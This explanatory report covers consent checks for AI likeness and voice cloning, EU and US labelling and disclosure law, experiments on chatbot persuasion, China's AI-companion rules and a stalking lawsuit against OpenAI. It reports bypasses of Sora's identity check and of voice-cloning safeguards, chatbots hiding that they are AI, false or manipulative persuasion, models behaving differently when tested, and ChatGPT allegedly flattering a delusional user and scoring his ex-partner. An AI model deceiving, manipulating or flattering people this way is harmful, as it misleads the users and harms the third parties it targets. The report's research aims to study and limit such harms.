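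A tool that copies a real person's face or voice can require that person to take part first. OpenAI built its video app Sora, released on September 30, 2025, around this kind of consent check. A chatbot can't use a similar check on a letter it writes, because it has nobody to ask whether the letter is honest.

### How people gave and withdrew consent

Sora turned written descriptions into short videos with sound. To appear in one, a user had to record what OpenAI first called a cameo and later a character. According to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, the app prompted new users to film themselves from several angles and record themselves speaking. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is filming a live person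 rather than a photograph or replayed video. OpenAI used the same recording to copy the person and as evidence that the person had agreed.

Users then chose who else could put them in videos. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists four options in a later version: only the user, people the user approves, mutual followers or everyone. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the app notified owners when someone used their cameo, and that they could approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said owners could also see other users' unpublished drafts containing their cameo and could revoke access at any time. Revoking access prevented new videos but could not remove copies that a friend had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

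The system suited people who wanted to be copied. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digitally manipulated images, recorded a cameo and used it to generate a video of himself explaining a mathematical concept from a hot-air balloon over the pyramids. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025), he wondered how soon he could make entire video lectures this way.

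OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that at launch the app blocked videos of real people who had not recorded a cameo, would not generate public figures from a written description, and restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. The card also gives test results for Sora's filters. For sexual content that used someone's likeness, for example, the filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly stopped 2.4% of harmless ones. But the card has no figure for the identity check, so readers can't tell how often one person could enroll as another.

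### Impostors, actors, the dead and lookalikes

Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it got past the identity check within 24 hours. Ostrovsky reports that its researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried, but he doesn't say how many people that was. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said "any smart 10th grader" could figure out the tools. OpenAI replied that it was continually strengthening Sora and that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system. Reality Defender benefits from public worry about deepfakes, but OpenAI did not deny the result in its reply.

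An impostor who passed the check would presumably also have taken over the later controls. Sora sent its notices to the account that had recorded the likeness, so a stranger who enrolled as a chief executive would have received the notices about videos of her and could have let everyone use her face without Sora notifying her.

Sora also copied people who had not enrolled. In a joint statement with OpenAI and others, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that Sora had generated the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent during its invite-only launch. OpenAI's policy had required an opt-in from the start. The company expressed regret, said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. The identity check could not have prevented this, because Cranston never used it. The model had probably learned his face and voice from its training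 data, and a separate filter had to recognize him and block the output. The statement doesn't explain what OpenAI changed in that filter or how well it now works.

Dead people can't consent by recording a cameo, and OpenAI initially let users depict historical figures without permission. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police. After King's estate complained, OpenAI blocked videos of him on October 16, 2025. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that their families should have the final say. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude someone.

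Sora was supposed to leave out living people unless they opted in, but it could include dead people until somebody objected. King's estate had enough standing to get a joint statement from OpenAI, but the actor Robin Williams's daughter had to use Instagram to ask people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

Lookalikes are even harder to handle. A man who looks like Cranston could truthfully enroll his own face, and the videos might still fool Cranston's fans. A filter that compared new users with famous people could stop him, but it would also keep him from using his own likeness. OpenAI later let users turn pets, toys and invented people into reusable characters too. Briefly's *OpenAI adds reusable 'characters' and video stitching to Sora* noted that the company hadn't explained how Sora would tell invented people from real ones if it accepted characters made with other AI tools.

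### The closure of Sora

AP (2026) reported on March 24, 2026 that OpenAI was closing the Sora app, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and website. OpenAI set September 24 as the end date for the API, which let other companies build the model into their own software. It offered no direct replacement. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), OpenAI also decided against video generation in ChatGPT, and its main motive was to save computing power for more profitable products. Complaints about impersonation don't seem to have been the deciding factor.

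The model may return without the app. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks between OpenAI and a startup whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, says the startup would adapt Sora for filmmakers, but the two sides had not settled whether it would get the model's parameters. If the startup gets them, it will have to decide which safeguards to rebuild. OpenAI tested its filters on videos from a version of the model that did not refuse requests, so at least some of Sora's protection came from software around the model.

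*Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published the day before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, describes a weaker form of consent. Users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone pictured had agreed. A woman could animate her grandparents' wedding photograph without asking them to install an app. But a pupil could also falsely attest that his teacher had agreed, and the teacher would not be notified because the video didn't use a cameo. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, perhaps because it had so little evidence of consent.

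### Six voice-cloning products

Voice-cloning companies had relied on such declarations for longer. Their software learns how a person sounds from a recording and can then read any text aloud in that voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six products it examined lacked basic safeguards against unauthorized cloning. Investigators had tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio.

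ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the customer only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. This may help a court later, since a customer who lied can't plead ignorance, but it doesn't involve the person whose voice is being cloned. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), Resemble AI required a real-time recording for a customer's first clone. The investigators got around this by playing existing audio, though the resulting clone was not "compelling". Even if the check had worked, it would have shown only that someone was speaking at that moment, not that they had agreed to have their voice cloned.

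Descript came closest to a real consent check because the speaker had to read out a statement agreeing to the clone. A fraudster who copies a woman's voice from a video of her giving a toast won't have a recording of her reading that statement. But he could fake one with another company's cloning tool, so Descript's protection depended partly on its competitors' safeguards. NBC Miami reported that only Descript's safeguard was somewhat effective.

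The market has since changed more than the checks have. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*, reported that Meta had bought the maker of PlayHT. Notevibes' *Best Play.ht Alternative in 2026*, a competitor's page, says the service closed on December 31, 2025. ElevenLabs already had other safeguards when Consumer Reports published its findings. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* mentions a voice test for customers and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. That system does not protect private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice is cloned for a scam.

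Speechify now displays a script for the speaker to read, which looks like Descript's check. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, found that the software didn't compare the recording with the script, and that customers could skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his voice, and had the clones read known scam messages, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. The complaint is advocacy, since it asks the authorities to act against Speechify, but the tests are simple and Speechify could easily refute them if they were wrong.

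It also notes that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025. That figure covers every kind of impostor, including those who only send text messages, so it doesn't show how much cloned voices contribute.

Hassan sent her letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), she asked how they confirm consent, how many users they had flagged, and what share of those users they caught before the software made a clone. The last figure would be especially useful because a company that catches most of these users after cloning is relying on monitoring rather than its consent check. ElevenLabs told Axios that it uses automated and human review. The other three did not immediately respond.

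### What consent, labels and disclosure can prove

A consent check happens before the software copies a person's face or voice. Developers can also label the finished file or make an AI system tell people that it isn't human. Each of these three measures addresses a different kind of deception, and the law treats them separately.

| Safeguard | What it can prove | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
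| Consent before creation | That the person copied agreed, if the check reached the right person | No general duty in the AI Act; privacy and image rights may apply | State laws on voice and likeness; a federal bill |
| Label or watermark | That a particular tool made or altered the file, if the mark survives | Machine-readable marks, and disclosure of deepfakes | No general federal duty; California requires marks from large providers |
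| Disclosure that one is an AI | That the other party is a machine, but not who controls it | Required unless it is obvious | No general federal duty; some states cover certain bots |

The EU's new ban on nudification systems makes the legality of intimate images depend on explicit consent, but the AI Act has no similar rule for an ordinary video of someone's face. Data protection law may restrict a company that processes a recognizable voice, and many European countries protect a person's image. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a law review post, notes that most U.S. states have some right against the misuse of one's likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers cloned voices. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death.

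The NO FAKES Act of 2026, still a federal bill, would give people control over AI copies of their voice and likeness and a quick way to have unauthorized copies removed, according to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the NO FAKES Act*. OpenAI and SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Removal can limit the spread of a fake advertisement, but it doesn't help a grandmother who has already wired bail money after one phone call that used a cloned voice.

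**Labels.** Sora attached C2PA metadata to its videos, a signed record in the file that identifies the tool that made the video. A valid record is good evidence of where a video came from, but a missing one proves very little, because the file may have lost it or the tool may never have added one. Sora also put a visible watermark on every video at launch, though by March 2026 OpenAI promised one on only "many" outputs. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that websites offering to remove the watermark appeared soon after the launch.

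Metadata also helps only people who look for it. The Verge points out that viewers have to upload a file to a checking site or install a browser extension. OpenAI had internal search tools for tracing a video back to Sora even without its marks, but outsiders couldn't use them. The company plans to delete users' Sora data and hasn't said in its notice whether it will still be able to trace clips still circulating after the app shuts down.

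Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers to add machine-detectable marks to generated content, although an amendment gave systems already on the market a few extra months. Businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect the same day, requires large providers to embed marks and offer a free detection tool. American lawmakers tend to prefer labels to bans because bans on speech can violate the First Amendment. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes after X sued.

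A label protects the audience more than the person shown. For example, a video of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a shop is just as insulting to his children if it has a watermark.

The AI Act also requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The United States has no equivalent rule for all chatbots. California forbids passing off a bot as human in order to sell something or influence a vote, and it requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person could mistake them for human.

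Disclosure matters most in long conversations, such as those in the romance-scam experiment, where the models followed instructions to hide that they were AI. Developers can also test it easily by asking the model what it is. But disclosure doesn't establish consent. An automated caller can truthfully say "I'm an AI assistant" in a doctor's cloned voice even if the doctor knows nothing about the call. The duty to disclose also doesn't apply when a criminal generates a single voice message and plays it over the phone, because the victim isn't talking to an AI system.

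### Parody, dubbing, historical film and lost voices

Requiring consent is a problem when a copy is meant to criticize someone, because that person can veto it. Under Sora's launch rules, a satirist could not make a video of a living president unless the president had recorded a cameo and let others use it. The NO FAKES bill and the AI Act are more permissive. The bill has exceptions for parody, criticism and news reporting, and the Act lets satirical and fictional works disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil them. OpenAI could have tried to judge which videos were parody, but a parody of a confession can look the same as a fake meant to deceive once someone cuts off the opening titles.

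Filmmakers have a similar difficulty depicting dead people. OpenAI blocked all depictions of King, including a respectful scene of a speech that nobody filmed. A more detailed California law, signed in September 2024, generally requires an estate's consent for a digital copy of a dead performer. It exempts satire and documentaries, provided that a documentary doesn't pass the copy off as an authentic recording. Applying the documentary exemption requires knowledge of the whole film, but a video generator receives only a single request.

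Dubbing is easier when the actor is alive and under contract. She can record a consent statement once, and the studio can then release her performance in twenty languages in a voice like her own. If she had no lawyer or union to negotiate for her, a second California law from the same day voids certain contract terms that would let a studio replace her work with a digital copy without describing the intended use. For older films, the studio may have to find the heirs of a whole cast.

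The better voice checks would exclude some of the people who need cloning most. A man who has lost his voice to throat cancer can't read Descript's statement aloud or speak live into Resemble's microphone. He has only a few old voicemails and a wedding video, the same kind of material a fraudster would upload. Products that require only a ticked checkbox would let him clone his voice immediately. A stricter company would need an employee to look at a letter from his clinic and perhaps watch him type his agreement on a video call. That might take half an hour, which could cost the company more than he pays in a month. Speechify advertises its cheapest plan with voice cloning at $19 a month.

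## The European ban on manipulative AI and the experiments on persuasion

A chatbot that copies nobody's voice and says it is an AI can still manipulate its user. The EU's AI Act has prohibited the most harmful kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. But advertisers, doctors and politicians also try to change what people think and do, usually by legal means, so the ban has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Researchers have tested how much chatbots can change people's opinions and behavior in three sets of experiments, with about 100,000 participants in total.

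### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if three conditions are all met. The AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

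The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these conditions, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A subliminal technique, such as an image flashed too quickly to register, works without the person noticing it. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or a weak moment, and it can count even if the person notices it but can't resist. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A technique can count even if nobody intended it, because a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn them because they improve its scores. An ordinary factual error by a chatbot generally doesn't count if the company has warned users and taken precautions.

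The distortion has to be more than a minor influence. Regulators ask how an average member of the targeted group would probably react, but they may look at one particular person if the system tailors its messages to individuals. They can act before anyone's behavior has changed.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A heart attack brought on by a fitness chatbot's reckless advice would count, but a bruise normally wouldn't. The harm must also plausibly follow from the technique, and the company's precautions count in its favor.

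Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because these people are presumed to be less able to protect themselves already. Extreme poverty counts as a specific situation, and heavy debt may. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely, so a companion app that exploits it is banned only if it meets the stricter conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

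### An advertisement and a chatbot

Two invented cases show how the conditions work. In the first, a hearing-aid maker uses AI to personalize advertisements for people who have agreed to it, showing a violinist to concertgoers and a family dinner to everyone else. In the second, a company offers older people a free chatbot for companionship and help with bills. After a few weeks, the chatbot falsely tells an 81-year-old widow that her bank is about to fail, and says she must move her savings that day into a fund that pays the company a commission.

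| Condition | Hearing-aid advertisement | Savings chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | An emotional appeal that is openly an advertisement | A false warning and a false deadline |
| Distorted behavior | Some readers buy, as with any advertisement | She moves savings she would have left alone |
| Impaired decision | No: readers know the seller and the price | Yes: she doesn't know that her bank is sound |
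| Significant harm | Unlikely | Likely loss of her savings |
| Exploited vulnerability | No: many buyers are old, but the advertisement doesn't use this to harm them | Yes, if the system picks older people because they are less likely to check |

The advertisement is lawful. Under the guidelines, using AI to personalize advertising is not manipulative in itself. The chatbot is very likely illegal, either under Article 5(1)(a) if it gives everyone the same false warning or under Article 5(1)(b) if it targets people because of their age.

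The hearing-aid maker could manipulate customers without breaking the ban. For example, its website could secretly use visitors' cameras to read their moods and offer more expensive models to people who looked sad. The guidelines treat a similar practice as manipulation, but a buyer who pays €50 too much has hardly suffered the significant harm that the ban requires. She would have to rely on consumer law, which has no such threshold.

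National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The maximum fines are the same as for the ban on nudification systems. If a case affects several countries, the Commission can decide whether the practice is illegal. The gaps in enforcement in Belgium, Austria and Croatia presumably affect the ban on manipulation too. Under the guidelines, authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. An authority would need evidence of what the system did, how it affected people and what harm was likely to follow. Much of that evidence would be in private conversations.

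### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws on several of their accounts. Suppose a charity's chatbot asks a woman to donate to a home for older people and tells her, truthfully, that many residents never have visitors. The chatbot chose this fact because her messages suggested that she felt guilty about neglecting her mother.

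On one account, a manipulator bypasses reason, whereas a persuader offers facts and arguments that the other person can examine and reject. Robert Noggle, one of the philosophers the study cites, describes manipulation as inducing a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts. The charity's chatbot is persuading the woman if her guilt is a reasonable response to the residents' situation, and manipulating her if it makes her feel far guiltier than she should. This account allows honest emotional appeals, but someone has to judge how much guilt is appropriate.

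A second account defines manipulation as exploiting a weakness. By this definition, the chatbot manipulates the woman even though it told the truth, because it picked the fact for its effect on something she was sensitive about. The definition covers a lot of targeted advertising. It may also cover a doctor who knows that a patient is vain and mentions that smoking causes wrinkles.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended a third account, which emphasizes hidden influence. On this account, the chatbot manipulates the woman if she doesn't know why it mentioned the visitors, so designers could prevent the manipulation by having the chatbot tell her. But a mother who says "don't worry about me, I'll just sit here alone" manipulates her son without hiding anything from him. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and that manipulators are instead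 careless about whether they give people good reasons.

The AI Act combines elements of each account and also requires harm. It does not prohibit what the charity does, because a modest donation is not a significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues treat the process as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, and measure it separately from the outcome.

### How far conversations moved opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of the experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. They used 19 models and 707 political issues, and told each model which side to argue. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had none.

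A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. This is an average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message.

When the researchers contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, though nobody checked whether the effect lasted longer than a month.

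Of the ways of arguing, using facts made the largest difference. A model told simply to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Personalization, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the model was given a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

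Extra training could increase a model's persuasiveness more than greater size could. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about six points to nine, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment could do something similar, and no company's safeguards would stop them.

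The more persuasive setups were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and may have run out of accurate ones.

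The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much lying can persuade. In a second analysis, among setups that made equally many claims, the ones with more false claims were not more persuasive.

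The European ban probably would not cover a chatbot that won votes with such claims. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological and financial harm, and mention harm to society as something that can make those harms worse. A voter who changes her mind about immigration because of three false statistics may not have suffered any physical, psychological or financial harm.

### Whether behavior followed

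A changed opinion matters less if people don't act on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, for seven minutes on average, were more likely to sign than a control group that had talked to a chatbot about something neutral. The difference was 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the petition's sponsor an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment.

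In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the methods raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

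The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing across the 15 setups in the first experiment (r = 0.05). With so few setups, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.5. But the result for factual arguments is consistent with this finding, and it makes the earlier study's opinion scores a weaker basis for predicting behavior.

Akbulut and colleagues studied more kinds of decisions, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and some chose between two invented food supplements. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group used no AI and read cards that favored one side. Participants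 could then act on their choice, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with reading cards | Willingness to act | Spending their own bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more with either AI condition | More willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Changed more with either AI condition | No clear difference in asking for an adviser | More willing to invest it |
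| Health | Mixed: more people switched sides only when the model had instructions to manipulate | No clear difference in asking for an adviser | No clear difference in buying the supplement |

The model used tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear in 30.3% of its replies about public policy when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. Yet the two conditions usually changed people about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an opposing group were associated with more. These associations are tentative because the researchers tested many of them without correcting for chance findings.

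The study shows that Gemini can influence people more than one-sided cards can, but not that it did so by manipulation. It counts everyone who changed as a success, including those persuaded by a good argument. The conversations may also have helped participants understand the funds better than the cards did. The researchers measured the effects only at the end of the session and then told participants about the deception, so the study doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

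All three teams paid people to take part. In the largest study, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average, so many people seem to have been interested. But outside a study, a person who dislikes a chatbot's politics may never start talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in both of their papers that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle to mass persuasion by chatbot. Companion apps already have their users' attention, but none of these experiments tested one.

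### What designers can do with the results

The results give little support to limiting personalization as a defense against political persuasion, since removing it would have reduced the chatbots' effect by less than half a point. But the experiments did not test a system that looks for people in debt or in grief and offers them something harmful. Akbulut and colleagues also note that other research has found larger effects from messages matched to a person's psychology. A designer still has good reason to keep a chatbot from using a customer's debts or bereavement to sell to them, and that restriction would allow the hearing-aid advertisement.

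Training for accuracy looks more promising. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, further training on successful conversations made Llama models about five percentage points more accurate without measurably changing how persuasive they were. A designer may be able to remove false claims and keep a chatbot's ability to argue. But the chatbot could still mislead people with a one-sided selection of true facts, all of which would pass a filter that checked each claim separately.

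Companies can also test how persuasive a model is before they release it, and Google published some of its results with Gemini 3 Pro. Counting manipulative tactics automatically is easy, but it can't replace tests on people because the counts didn't reliably predict who would change their mind. Results from one setting also transfer poorly to others. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tested only in Britain could badly misjudge a model's effect in India.

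Such tests also need a sensible comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included a short video of a human advocate alongside four companies' chatbots, which lets researchers compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Somebody still has to decide how much persuasion is too much. A rule against releasing any model able to move opinions by ten points might also block a good tutor. The European ban is about significant harm, but researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to that, so the tests have to use small sums of money and invented supplements.

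A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards. The European Commission gives this as an example of a deceptive technique, which the ban may cover if significant harm is likely.

### China's rules on AI companions

China goes further than the EU by regulating designs that make people emotionally dependent. Its measures on "human-like interaction services" took effect on July 15, 2026. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that they cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistants and education. Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people.

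According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Unlike the European ban, this wording sets no threshold of significant harm.

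Some of the rules are specific enough for an engineer to implement. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Users who show signs of dependence must see pop-up reminders that the companion is an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, a separate reminder must show how long the session has lasted. Xinhua describes the two-hour reminder as a general rule, while the law firm says it applies to users who show signs of dependence.

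"Excessively" and "dependence" are much harder to build into software. A widower who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening may be dependent on it, or he may be lonely and dealing with it sensibly. To tell the difference, the provider would have to monitor his conversations, including some of the most private things he writes, for signs of distress. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article (董 and 汪, 2026), criticizes the definitions and the crude way the rules identify vulnerable groups. It proposes that regulators consider a user's mental condition as well as age, which would suit the widower's case better but require even more intimate data.

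Fines reach only about $30,000, far below the European maximum, but the authorities can order a provider to stop the service. Providers must complete a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it. The same measures that protect users from manipulation also restrict what companions may tell them about politics, because they ban content that harms national honor or violates "socialist core values".

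The rules had immediate drawbacks. Xinhua reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. The headline of CNA's *'Like my lover': Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions* (2026) suggests how attached some users were to the companions they lost. A ban on dependence does not relieve the loneliness that led people to the apps, and Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who are looking for comfort.

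American states have taken a narrower approach. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with laws in New York and California. According to 辛, the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider social lives. The American approach suits the widower if he knows what he is doing, but it protects him less if the app is designed to be hard to leave.

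### Quitting smoking and leaving conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also help people. A chatbot that can talk people into a conspiracy theory can presumably also talk people out of one, and a chatbot that gets people to sign petitions might get them to quit smoking. The experiments did not test either use, and the petition results may not carry over to harder changes such as dieting, according to that study. Still, these possible uses are a strong argument against removing a model's ability to persuade altogether. Doing so would hurt doctors and teachers, while a propagandist could still train a small open-weight model to persuade.

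It is a weaker argument against banning particular techniques, because the helpful uses may not need them. Someone who wants to change a conspiracy theorist's mind can use facts, which changed opinions the most in both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. Accuracy matters especially here, because if more than a third of the chatbot's claims are wrong, as with GPT-4o when it was told to use facts, a suspicious listener will soon catch one and have good reason to distrust the rest.

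Most people who install an app to quit smoking already want to quit, like the supporters who only needed prompting to sign. Planning was among the most effective methods for those supporters, and a chatbot can openly help a smoker plan what to do when a colleague offers a cigarette.

The European guidelines permit more than this. They describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and conclude that the ban doesn't apply because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. They also state that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, which seems inconsistent with its use of subliminal techniques. The chatbot still manipulates its users on the hidden-influence account, however good the result. A designer could avoid the problem by asking each smoker for consent first,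 as in the guidelines' example of a language course whose students agree to subliminal lessons.

A user's consent at the start doesn't make everything an AI system does later acceptable. Suppose a man quits smoking with a companion app that talks to him whenever he wants a cigarette, and six months later he still talks to it for three hours a night. The European guidelines would probably allow this unless the attachment was likely to do him serious harm. The Chinese measures would probably require the app to interrupt him after two hours to remind him how long he has been talking, perhaps at the moment he most wants a cigarette.

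## Human review and the stalking lawsuit against OpenAI

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and that he used it to harass her. Her lawsuit concerns harm to someone other than the user, whereas a companion app that keeps a lonely man talking for three hours a night mainly puts him at risk. She says OpenAI closed the man's account after its software flagged him, then reopened it the next day. Much of her case therefore concerns human review, which should still protect people after a model has failed to refuse.

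### What Doe alleges

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Doe in a San Francisco court on April 9, describes the man as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, he came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough" and treated helicopters near his home as a sign that someone was watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he answered that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

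After Doe ended the relationship, her ex-boyfriend asked ChatGPT to analyze the breakup. It produced dozens of reports about her that looked like clinical assessments, and he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. People who would ignore an angry email from an ex-boyfriend might take a scored report more seriously, and he could produce reports faster than she could rebut them.

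When she sued, Doe had not seen his conversations with ChatGPT. She relied on what he had sent her, including emails between him and OpenAI that he had blind-copied her on.

| Date | What happened, according to Doe | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2025 | OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day | OpenAI's emails to him |
| August 29 | OpenAI apologized and restored the account | OpenAI's email to him |
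| August 31 | He sent OpenAI a link to a report that named Doe, while complaining about his missing paid subscription; OpenAI replied only about the subscription | Their emails |
| About September 25 | His list of conversations included one titled "Violence list expansion" | A screenshot he sent her |
| November 13 and 14 | Doe reported him and asked for a permanent ban; OpenAI's support desk called her report "extremely serious and troubling" | Her email and the reply |
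| December 31 to January 6 | He threatened her by voicemail and text, and used ChatGPT to encode a message about her disappearance | The messages |

Police arrested him in January on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on April 8 it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there.

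Doe's lawyers claim more at the start of the complaint than this evidence supports. They write that a member of OpenAI's safety team reviewed an account containing the "Violence list expansion" conversation and decided that closing the account had been a mistake. But the screenshot dates from about four weeks after OpenAI reopened the account, so that conversation may not have existed at the time of the review. The emails they quote also don't show whether a person or a program made the decision. Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", is probably less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses.

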